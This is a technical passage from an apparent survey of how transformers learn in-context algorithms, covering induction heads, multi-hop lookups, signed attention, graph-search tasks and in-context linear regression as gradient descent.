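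The recurrent networks learned all the processes, trained faster than the transformers, and made smaller errors throughout. A recurrent network carries a running state from one token to the next, as Bayesian updating does, so its architecture suits the task better. Hu and colleagues narrowed the gap by feeding a transformer's output back in as input every few tokens during training. This reduced errors and let shallow transformers handle longer sequences, but slowed training.

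For processes that forget quickly, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a solution very similar to constrained updating. On one process with three states, a single layer with one head was enough. Attention gathered a few recent tokens, and the output layer applied almost exactly the weights of the best linear predictor based on the last eight. Like the constrained formula, such a predictor adds up one contribution per token. Dai and colleagues used only processes with positive eigenvalues, so their result doesn't test whether negative ones require a second head.

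The researchers also gave 12 pretrained language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, long sequences from processes with four states. The models had to infer each process from the prompt, and in most cases their predictions approached the best possible ones as the prompt grew. No single algorithm matched the models' behaviour on every process. The researchers could sometimes read the relevant information from early layers even though later layers did not use it. Finding beliefs in the residual stream therefore doesn't show that they drive the model's predictions.

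### Negative attention weights

The need for a second head comes from softmax, which makes every weight positive. Several newer designs drop this restriction. *Differential Transformer* (2024) subtracts one attention pattern from another and applies the result to a shared set of value vectors:

weights = softmax(scores₁) − λ · softmax(scores₂)

This puts the two-head solution inside one head. For Mess3 with x = 0.5 and a long context, the first pattern can cover the even distances and the second the odd ones, each with weights that fall by a factor of four every two steps. With λ = 0.5, the difference is then exactly proportional to 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. The design is meant to cancel noise in attention rather than to represent alternating influences. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) notes that it uses considerably more computation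 and memory than standard attention with the same number of parameters.

Cog Attention, which Lv and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes softmax from the sizes of the scores and then restores their signs. As *Integral Transformer* (2025) describes it, the weights are

weights = sign(scores) · softmax(|scores|)

A strongly negative score therefore produces a large negative weight. *ZeroS* (2026) instead removes the uniform part of softmax, which is 1/t for t tokens. The remaining weights sum to zero, so some are negative unless all are zero.

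Evidence is mixed on whether negative weights help on ordinary data. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) shows that transformers still train well when some weights are negative and the weights don't sum to one. In *XCTFormer* (2026), a model for time series, allowing negative weights improved performance by about 1.3 per cent over a version that set them to zero. But when *cosFormer* (2022) replaced softmax with simpler functions, the one that removed negative values did better than two that kept them, perhaps because it excluded irrelevant tokens.

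The most direct test would be to train a signed attention layer with one head on Mess3 with x above 1/3, but no one seems to have published this. In principle, it should succeed where a standard head fails. The practical gain might be small, since a second standard head already solves the problem and most transformers have many heads. Signed weights would not help with RRXOR, where the corrections from earlier tokens are zero.

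## Looking things up in the prompt: induction heads and chained lookups

The transition probabilities of Mess3 are the same in every sequence, so a network can store them in its weights. Other regularities exist only in the prompt. If "Mira Voss" appears in a story and "Mira" appears again a page later, the model can look up what followed "Mira" the first time. The circuit that does this is called an induction head, a term *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) attributes to Elhage and colleagues.

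### Two layers, two steps

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses the string "baebcabebdea" as an example. The last token is a, and the task is to predict the next one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
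| Record of the token before | – | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e |

In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and adds a copy of it to the residual stream. This creates the records in the bottom row. In the second layer, a head at the last position uses its own token, a, as a query and compares it with the records. Positions 3 and 7 match, so the head attends to them and copies their own tokens, e and b.

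If the head prefers recent matches, it predicts b. If it attends to both matches equally, it gives e and b a probability of one half each. In general, the equal-weight version computes

P(next token is s) = (times s followed the current token) / (times any token followed the current token)

The first layer attends by position and the second by content. Each layer only needs to perform the selection described in an earlier section, but the second depends on the first layer's output.

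### Why one layer is not enough

Without the records, the key at position 7 contains only the token b and its position. A single layer can find the earlier a at position 6, but it then copies that a instead of the b after it. Induction involves three tokens (the current one, its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence), but an attention score compares only two.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turn this into a lower bound on size. Their proof uses a game in which Alice has k bits and Bob has a number i. Alice sends Bob one message, from which he must work out her i-th bit. She doesn't know i, so her message needs at least k bits. The players can write the game as an induction task:

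e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

The f's are Alice's bits. Bob sets the i-th e to "?" and all the others to 0. The token after the earlier "?" is then the bit he wants.

A head's output at the last position is a weighted average, which splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. For each head, Alice can summarise her part as one average vector and one total weight, and Bob can add his own part. If a one-layer transformer solved the task, these summaries would do the work of k bits, so they must contain at least k bits. For inputs of length n, this gives

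heads × width × bits of precision ≥ constant × n

Two layers with one head each need only constant width and a precision that grows with log n.

This bound rules out one-layer solutions only on long inputs. With 8 heads, a width of 64 and 16-bit numbers, the product is 8,192, and the proof applies only to inputs of tens of thousands of tokens. Trained one-layer networks fail on much shorter inputs. The bound allows any encoding of the prompt that fits into the vectors, but gradient descent apparently doesn't find such encodings.

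### How training finds the circuit

Each half of an induction head seems useless without the other, so it isn't obvious why gradient descent would build either. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies a task in which each position has a "parent", an earlier position that its token depends on. The parents are the same in all sequences, but each sequence has its own transition probabilities. If each position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain.

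In two-layer networks with one head per layer, trained on sequences of 20 tokens, the first layer learned to attend to each position's parent. The second layer compared the current token with the parents' tokens, as an induction head does.

The explanation lies in the gradient of the first layer. For each position i and earlier position j, it is roughly

(strength of matching in layer 2) × (statistical dependence between tokens i and j)

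For the parent, the second factor equals a form of mutual information, a measure of how much one token reveals about another. Information can only be lost along a chain, so no other position scores as high as the parent. Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest and ends up close to 1. In a second stage of training, the matching in layer 2 sharpens and the loss approaches its minimum.

The proof assumes part of the answer, because it fixes all weights at zero except the two blocks that the circuit uses, trains the layers one after the other, and starts layer 2 with a slight preference for matching tokens. Without that preference, the first factor would be zero and layer 1 would receive no training signal. But in the experiments, training produced the same weights without these restrictions. Nichani and colleagues also prove that the trained circuit works for transition probabilities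 unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too rare.

When each token has k parents, the authors construct a solution with k heads in the first layer, one for each parent. Trained networks converge to this solution, but the theory doesn't explain how each head comes to attend to a different parent. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent the required circuit no matter how many previous tokens each token depends on.

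### Token frequencies first, then transitions

Training usually passes through a simpler solution first. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer networks without MLPs on Markov chains with two or three states, drawing new transition probabilities for every sequence. The best prediction adds one to each count:

P(j follows i) = (times j followed i + 1) / (times any token followed i + number of states)

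With two states, if token 1 has had eight successors and six of them were 2, the estimate for 2 is 7/10.

The networks began with uniform predictions. They soon learned to predict each token by its frequency in the prompt, ignoring the current token. After a long plateau, the loss dropped suddenly as an induction head formed, and predictions became nearly optimal. One-layer networks never showed this sudden drop.

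Edelman and colleagues trace the switch to alignment between the layers. In their simplified model, the second layer starts to match tokens after one gradient step, and the first layer gets a useful signal to attend to the previous token only after that. This agrees with the gradient formula of Nichani and colleagues, in which the first layer learns in proportion to how strongly the second layer matches tokens. The evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in full transformers.

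The partial solution based on token frequencies seems to slow down learning of the full solution. Networks trained on chains in which token frequencies carry no information learned much faster and mostly skipped the plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

The first layer also learns to look back one, three or five tokens while the induction head is forming, though only the previous token is useful. This follows from the gradient formula. For a two-state chain, the formula's dependence term at distance d equals λ^(d+1), where λ is the chain's second eigenvalue. With random transition probabilities, λ is as likely to be positive as negative, so its odd powers average to zero. The term therefore averages 1/6 at distance 1, zero at distance 2, 1/15 at distance 3 and zero at distance 4.

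When each token depends on the previous two, training has four stages. The network first predicts every token with equal probability, then uses the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, and finally of triples. Networks with three heads per layer reached the last stage, but those with one head per layer predicted no better than they could have from pairs alone.

Staged learning doesn't require a circuit that spans layers. The single-layer networks of Yüksel and colleagues also learned in stages, as heads moved one at a time to less influential groups of positions. Whenever a head moved, the others compensated for its lost contribution. The heads could separate because their attention differed slightly at the start. When it started out exactly equal, they never separated, and the model learned only the first group. When all three groups were equally influential, the model learned one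 and then the other two together.

### Reading the chain or recognising it

A network that sees only a few different chains in training can instead memorise them and use the prompt to recognise the right one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on K fixed ten-state chains. They distinguish four phases according to whether the network memorises or generalises and whether it uses single tokens or neighbouring pairs.

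All networks first predicted from token frequencies. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised the chains, using single tokens at first and gradually moving to pairs. With more chains, they switched abruptly to an induction head, which also works on new chains. With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, this ability was temporary, and the networks switched to memorising after enough further training. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how long that switch took with fewer chains.

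The memorising circuit works differently from an induction head. The first layer and its MLP encode each pair of neighbouring tokens as a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole prompt, and the last MLP combines the average with the current token to retrieve stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with the average from a different chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that chain.

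To explain the abrupt switch to induction, they reduce the circuit to two numbers. The number δ measures how strongly the first layer favors the previous token, and β measures how strongly the second layer matches the current token with the records. In a rough calculation, only the product βδ affects the loss near the plateau. Changing one number alone then has no effect on the loss, and making both negative lowers it as much as making both positive.

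A more careful calculation shows two weak effects that move training in the right direction. The next token is slightly more likely than usual to repeat the token before the current one, which raises δ. And while the first layer still averages over all earlier tokens, the averages for tokens that often follow the current token contain slightly more of the current token, which raises β. The effect on β is larger on long sequences, so β grows faster. Once both numbers are large enough, softmax sharpens attention and the loss falls steeply.

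Two tests support this account. When the researchers resampled the second-to-last token, which removes the direct push on δ, δ grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The time until the switch grew roughly as N/log N, where N is the sequence length, as predicted. The theory doesn't cover more sophisticated optimisers or other position encodings.

The threshold of 94 chains depends on whether an induction head or a memorising circuit forms first. Near the threshold, networks with different random starts either built an induction head or memorised, with few in between. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain made memorising faster and raised the threshold tenfold.

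*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) followed 12 training runs of a three-layer network and identified three different induction circuits that compete during training.

### Induction heads in language models

Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads emerge abruptly during the training of language models, and that in-context learning jumps at the same time. They also argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) summarises their findings as showing that the heads form very early at every model size, provided the model has at least two layers and several attention heads.

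Later work confirms that induction heads matter but narrows this last claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all induction heads in three models while they predicted artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and became much worse in the one with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

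Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that, in three models, removing these heads harmed performance on tasks demonstrated with a few examples more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement in next-token prediction as the context gets longer. Yin and Steinhardt had reported the same split in 2025. This split loosely resembles the two mechanisms in Gibson and colleagues' small networks, where one circuit looks up what happened in the prompt and the other recognises the task.

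### Chaining the lookups

Some questions need several lookups in a row. To find the capital of the country where a person was born, a model has to look up the country first. The k-hop induction task is an abstract version of this. In the string above, one hop from the final a leads to the b at position 7. The most recent b before that is at position 4, so a second hop leads to the c at position 5.

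Making the hops one at a time would take k + 1 layers. Sanford and colleagues construct a faster solution. After two layers, every position knows where one hop from it leads. In the third layer, each position attends to that destination and copies the destination stored there, which takes it two hops. The fourth layer does the same with two-hop destinations and reaches four hops. The total depth is

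⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

Sixteen hops therefore take 6 layers instead of 17, with one head per layer and constant width. The construction works because all positions, including those that turn out to be irrelevant, compute their hops in parallel.

Assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, a transformer of moderate size needs at least roughly logarithmic depth. Recurrent networks need either k layers or a memory that grows with the input. A one-layer transformer with a scratchpad must write at least k intermediate tokens, unless it is very large. More heads are a poor substitute for depth, since *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention layer with k heads and no MLP can't make k + 1 hops.

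Training can find the fast solution. Sanford and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 6 layers on strings of 100 tokens, mixing tasks from 0 to 16 hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the network could learn: four layers handled 4 hops, five handled 8 and six handled 16. The attention patterns closely matched intermediate steps of the construction. (A later section compares k-hop results with the predictions of several theories.)

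Mixing easy and hard examples was probably essential. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a similar task, in which the answer is a composition of k functions. It proves that a broad class of learners, used as a model of gradient descent, needs computation or data exponential in k. The paper's remedy is to include easier compositions in training. One-hop examples can teach the first two layers, and the third can then build on what they compute. Without these examples, all the layers have to be right before the answer improves.

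### The globality barrier

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general measure of this difficulty. Its main example is the cycle task. The input lists the connections of a graph with 2n points, which form either one large cycle or two cycles of length n. The model has to decide whether two given points are in the same cycle. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so a network that considers fewer than n of them can't do better than guessing.

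The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the number of times each token appears in the input, give a non-negligible amount of information about the answer. Non-negligible means that the amount shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the input length. The cycle task has degree at least n. The parity of k hidden bits has degree k if k is at most half the input length. Majority has degree 0 because the counts alone determine the answer.

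Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers trained from random weights can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if its degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove that a transformer fails on a variant of the cycle task with one or three cycles. The proof assumes random position encodings, no causal mask, and gradients computed over the whole distribution of inputs. In experiments on the original task, training time grew steeply with n, and a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps when n was 7 or more.

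The barrier concerns what transformers can learn. Suitable weights do exist, since Sanford and colleagues prove that transformers of logarithmic depth can determine which points of a graph are connected. The barrier also does not cover every difficulty. Transformers struggle with parity over all the bits of a long string, even though it has degree 0. The conjecture allows the network to grow with the input, while Hahn and Rofin's sharpness results apply to a network of fixed size.

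Random graphs can hide the problem. On graphs with 24 points and 24 random connections, a transformer reached more than 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Further tests suggested it relied on clues such as how many connections each point had.

### Scratchpads that forget

Abbe and colleagues prove that giving the model room for intermediate steps isn't enough to overcome the barrier. Someone also has to choose steps that are each easy to learn. For the cycle task, the model can follow the connections from the starting point and write down each point it passes. Each step then has a degree of at most 3, and transformers learn the task.

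But they learn it in a brittle way. A model trained on 10-step paths failed when tested on 20-step paths, even though all the graphs had 40 points. It had adapted to the length of the scratchpad it was trained on.

An inductive scratchpad prevents this by hiding old steps. When the model writes a new state, it can attend only to the question and the latest state, and the positions are renumbered so that every step looks like the first. The model therefore learns a single rule for getting from one state to the next, and on the cycle task it could apply that rule more times than it had in training. The implementation uses two special tokens and a modified attention mask.

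The same method extended parity from 30 bits in training to 50 or 55. For addition, one format extended the length from 10 digits in training to 20, and another from 4 to 26. The second format uses a less natural input, with random tokens and numbers that shift at each step. Results also varied between random starts. Someone has to know the right sequence of states to use the inductive scratchpad, so it shows what a suitable bias can do but not how a model might acquire one.

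### Graph search and the path-star task

The training signal can determine whether a model learns to search at all. In the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, several arms of equal length extend from a starting point. The model receives all the connections in random order and a target at the end of one arm, and it has to write out that arm from the start. The only real choice is the first point after the start. With D arms, ordinary language models picked the correct point no more often than chance, 1/D.

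The usual training method, teacher forcing, contributes to this failure. At each step, the model receives the correct previous points, even if it would have predicted others. It can therefore predict most of the arm by looking up what follows the previous point in the list, much as an induction head does. In an arm of five points, the question gives the first and last, and the model can look up the third and fourth this way. Only the second requires a search back from the target, so the model has to learn the whole search from one token per example.

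Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as evidence against next-token prediction for planning. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that small changes make the task learnable for small networks of the same type. One change is to hide or replace some of the previous points during training. If the second point is hidden, the model has to find the third from the target, which takes one fewer step than finding the second. Other changes include setting targets in the middle of an arm, varying arm lengths, training on branching trees, and making the model predict several future points at once.

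Frydenlund argues that all of these work by giving the network easier versions of the same search. Training doesn't have to block the shortcut, since varying the arm length also works and leaves the shortcut available. This explanation fits the k-hop results, where short chains probably prepared the network for long ones.

Some failures suggest that the hard part is following an arm, not choosing one. In one experiment, the model first had to list the first and last point of every arm in pairs. Given a first point, it just had to follow that arm to its end, but only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The causal mask adds to the difficulty because the model needs different rules depending on which of two connections appears first. The model could learn the original task when each arm's connections appeared in order, even though they were still mixed with those of other arms.

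None of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs, and the graphs in these experiments had at most five arms and at most 15 points per arm. Saparov and colleagues (2025) also found that learning failed on more general graphs as the graphs got larger, and that a scratchpad for depth-first search didn't solve the problem. Abbe and colleagues had more success with such a scratchpad, but they used cycles, which never branch, so their model never had to backtrack.

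### Comparing three tokens at once

Induction gets around the limits of pairwise scores because each position has to store only one other token, its predecessor. Other tasks require storing more. In Match3, the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of M. An earlier layer could combine the numbers in pairs, but n tokens form about n²/2 pairs and there are only n positions to store them.

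Three-way attention, also called 2-simplicial attention, gives a score to each combination of a destination i and two sources j and k:

score(i, j, k) = Σ_c q_i[c] · k_j[c] · k′_k[c]

Here c runs over the components of the query and of two separate keys. Softmax then spreads the weight over pairs of source tokens instead of single ones. In principle, this makes induction possible in one layer, because one score can check both that token j equals the current token and that k comes right after j.

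*Fast and Simplex* (2025) shows how a version of this attention solves Match3 in a single layer. It places the numbers on a circle, as networks do for modular addition, and uses a score proportional to

cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ)/M)

This is largest exactly when the sum is a multiple of M. The construction adds a blank pair with value 0, which receives the attention weight if no other pair matches. With m matching pairs, the output is about m/(m + 1), so it is about 0 without a match and at least about 1/2 with one or more.

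The standard layer's disadvantage also appears in experiments. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) found that ordinary attention lagged behind three-way attention on Match3 as training data and depth increased. Triangle multiplication, which removes the storage problem by storing a separate vector for every pair of tokens, did best in shallow networks.

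The obstacle is the amount of computation, since a thousand tokens form a million ordered pairs but a billion ordered triples. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the computation, including limiting the sources to a window of nearby tokens. Its own method covers all previous tokens by replacing one of the two searches with a running summary. The paper combines layers that use this method with layers that need less computation.

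## Linear regression from examples in the prompt

An induction head predicts a token by copying one that appeared earlier, which doesn't help when the answer isn't in the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each x is a vector of d numbers and each label y equals w · x for some hidden vector w. The prompt ends with a new x, and the model has to predict its label. Every prompt has a different w, so the model must infer it from the examples.

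The standard method, least squares, chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, d examples are enough for an exact answer. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on this task with d = 20, drawing a new w for each of 32 million prompts. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It can't have done this by remembering vectors from training, because even the best-matching of the 32 million would give an error of about 0.2.

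### Attention as a gradient step

A single attention head without softmax can already do part of this. Let each token contain a pair (x, y), with 0 in place of the unknown label. If the query and key read x and the value reads y, the head's output at the last token is

Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Gradient descent leads to the same sum. The loss on the examples is (1/2n) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient at w = 0 is −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One step with learning rate η therefore gives

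w₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with prediction w₁ · x = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The output-value circuit can supply the constant η/n.

If w = (2, −1), the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) have labels 2 and −1. Their inner products with the new input (1, 3) are 1 and 3, so the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, which is correct. If the second example is instead (1, 1), its label is 1, the inner products are 1 and 4, and the sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6. The correct answer is still −1, so no positive learning rate gives even the right sign. The error arises because the two examples are not orthogonal, and a single gradient descent step doesn't correct for that. More steps do, but even at the best fixed learning rate each one removes only about a quarter of the remaining error in w, so it takes 16 steps to reduce the error below 1 per cent of its starting value.

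### What one layer learns

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights for this step and then trained a layer without softmax on random problems with ten dimensions and ten examples. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. Apart from a rescaling, its weights also matched the constructed ones so closely that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way, because the learning rate suited only the original scale.

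Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that no such layer can do better on average than a preconditioned gradient step, which rescales the gradient separately in each direction. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and labels without noise. If the inputs have variance λᵢ along their i-th principal direction, the best factor for that direction is

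1 / [((n + 1)/n) · λᵢ + (1/n) · Σₖ λₖ]

The step is therefore shorter in directions where the inputs vary more, and shorter overall when there are few examples. If every variance is 1, the factor is n/(n + d + 1). With d = 20 and n = 40, even this optimal step leaves an error of 21/61, or 0.34. Garg and colleagues' transformer reached an error of 0.0006, so it must do far more than take one step.

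In most prompts, x and y are separate tokens, and the model has to join them first. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts, and its first layer learned to combine neighbouring tokens, much like the first half of an induction head. The second layer then took one gradient step. Training succeeded only when the first layer, which has to select a single neighbour, used softmax.

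### What further layers add

A stack of L layers can take L gradient steps, but trained stacks usually did better than that. von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

x ← (I − γS) x, where S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

S measures how strongly the loss curves in each direction. The transformation shrinks the inputs most where the curvature is greatest. This makes the curvatures more alike, so the next gradient step reduces the error at a similar rate in every direction. For the overlapping examples above, one transformation with γ = 0.2 reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature from 6.9 to 1.8.

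The theory is weaker for deep networks than for a single layer. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues identify the best weights only within a restricted family. For more layers, they show that certain gradient methods, including GD++, correspond to points where the training loss is flat, which may not be minima. But in their experiments with three layers, the loss at such points was close to zero.

### Softmax and kernel smoothing

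With softmax, the head computes an average of the labels instead of a sum:

prediction = μ · Σᵢ yᵢ exp(ω xᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(ω xⱼ · x)

Here μ scales the output and ω sets how sharply the head focuses. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, in which examples more similar to the new input get more weight. When all the vectors have length 1, the weights follow a Gaussian curve in the distance between x and xᵢ. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows that the width of this curve is the square root of the softmax temperature, which is 1/ω here.

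In the first example above, with ω = μ = 1, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88 and the prediction is −0.64 instead of −1. If the new input doubles to (2, 6), the right answer doubles to −2, but the prediction only falls to −0.95. It cannot go below −1, the lowest label. A larger μ would widen the range of predictions but would not make them linear in the input.

Kernel smoothing has an advantage on other functions because the head can adjust how many neighbours it averages over. If the function is constant, for example, the head should weight all the noisy labels equally. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) points out that attention without softmax can't adapt this way, since rescaling its scores leaves the relative weights unchanged.

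A second head makes the softmax layer nearly linear. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models with d = 5 and 40 noisy examples. A single head learned ω ≈ 0.52 and μ ≈ 1.42. With two heads, one learned ω ≈ 0.13 and μ ≈ 3.50, and the other learned the same values with negative signs. For small ω, exp(ωs) is close to 1 + ωs. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the constant part and leaves

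prediction ≈ (2μω/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) · x

where x̄ is the mean input. This is one gradient step on centred inputs. Its learning rate, 2μω, was 0.89 in the trained model, and the theory gives an optimum of 0.88. As with Mess3 when the influence of a token changes sign, the layer needs a pair of opposed heads. Further heads made no difference to the final predictor.

Softmax attention copes better than linear attention when the number of examples changes. He and colleagues trained models on prompts with 40 examples, then tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. The error of the softmax models kept falling as examples were added, while that of the linear attention models began to rise after 40. The linear layer had learned a scale suited to a sum of 40 terms, so a longer sum makes its predictions too large. Softmax divides by the total, which turns the sum into an average. Averaging dilutes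 the signal when a head has to find one token, but here every example is useful.

### Do transformers learn gradient descent?

For one layer without softmax, the evidence is strong. For full transformers, plain gradient descent is too slow to explain the results. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained 12-layer transformers on the task of Garg and colleagues, fitted a new readout to each layer, and compared the predictions with those of known algorithms. One of these was the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

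M_new = 2M − M S M

Multiplying out gives I − M_new S = (I − M S)², so each iteration squares the remaining error. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001, whereas gradient descent shrinks its error by a roughly constant factor per step.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Fu and colleagues also trained on inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half the directions than in the rest. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer's final layers still matched about 21 Newton iterations. An LSTM trained on the original task made much larger errors and fitted recent examples better than early ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that it has to learn from examples as they arrive because its memory is limited, while attention can return to all of them.

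These comparisons rule out one plain gradient step per layer, but they don't single out Newton's method. BFGS, another fast method, showed a similar match, and similar outputs don't prove that two algorithms work alike. GD++ may also account for much of the speed, because its transformation triples the highest power of S with every layer, while a plain gradient step raises it by one. Fu and colleagues cite later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues in which a variant of gradient descent reached Newton-like speed. The two sides may therefore be describing closely related computations.

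A transformer could also compute the least-squares solution directly. With a single input variable, this is w = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ xᵢ². Attention can compute both sums, but it has no obvious way to divide one by the other. Gradient descent avoids the division by using repeated multiplication and addition instead. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) notes that layer norm offers another way, since it divides by a quantity computed from its input. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a trained model with linear attention mainly learned this closed-form solution, not the steps of gradient descent.

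### Shifted inputs

Inputs unlike those in training are a stricter test, because two algorithms that agree on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues rescaled either the hidden vector or the inputs and measured the error after 40 examples. Least squares would have had zero error at every scale.

| Scale relative to training | Error, hidden vector rescaled | Error, inputs rescaled |
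|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.58 |

The transformer performed much better when the hidden vector w was rescaled than when the inputs were. An iterative method whose step sizes are fixed during training would show the same pattern, because the right step size depends on the inputs and not on w. The transformer also stopped improving after about ten examples when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Fu and colleagues' networks handled such inputs, but they had been trained on them. The learned algorithm is therefore more general than a list of memorized answers, but not as general as least squares.

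Work on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a prompt designed to cause errors, supports the same conclusion. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites 2024 work in which attacks that fooled one regression transformer often failed against classical algorithms, and even against transformers trained from a different random start. More computation during training may make the solution more general. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) applied one linear layer repeatedly before each prediction. More repetitions brought the layer closer to a generic gradient-descent solver and improved its results on shifted data, even when its error on familiar data was already zero.

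### Few tasks or many

So far, nearly every training prompt has had a new w. With a limited pool of M vectors, a model can do better in training by memorising them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared transformers with the two ideal strategies. The memorising strategy averages the vectors in the pool, giving vector w⁽ᵐ⁾ a weight proportional to

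exp(−(squared error of w⁽ᵐ⁾ on the examples so far) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With σ² = 0.25, as in their experiments, a vector with a squared error of 1 gets e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times the weight of one that fits perfectly. The general strategy is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise:

w = (S + σ²I)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

It is the best possible strategy when w can be any vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

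With d = 8 and up to 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising strategy and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more prompts from the same pool made the model more like the memorising strategy when the pool had up to about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. From 2¹⁵ tasks, it made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The researchers call this crossover the task-diversity threshold. A model with 2¹⁵ tasks was trained on each one about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

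The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks as d increased from 8 to 32, although the number of vectors needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with d. Weight decay lowered the threshold. Making a small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a larger model can memorise more easily.

The range of tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks whose directions covered a narrow or wide range of angles. Models generalised to nearly opposite directions only if the training tasks extended to roughly 120° from a central direction, and this angle did not change with model depth.

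### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training data better, but it requires storing every task, so it is more complex. They treat a model's prediction as a mixture of the two strategies, in which the log-odds of memorising after N training steps are

c · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

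ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. They fitted the constants α, β and c to the trained networks.

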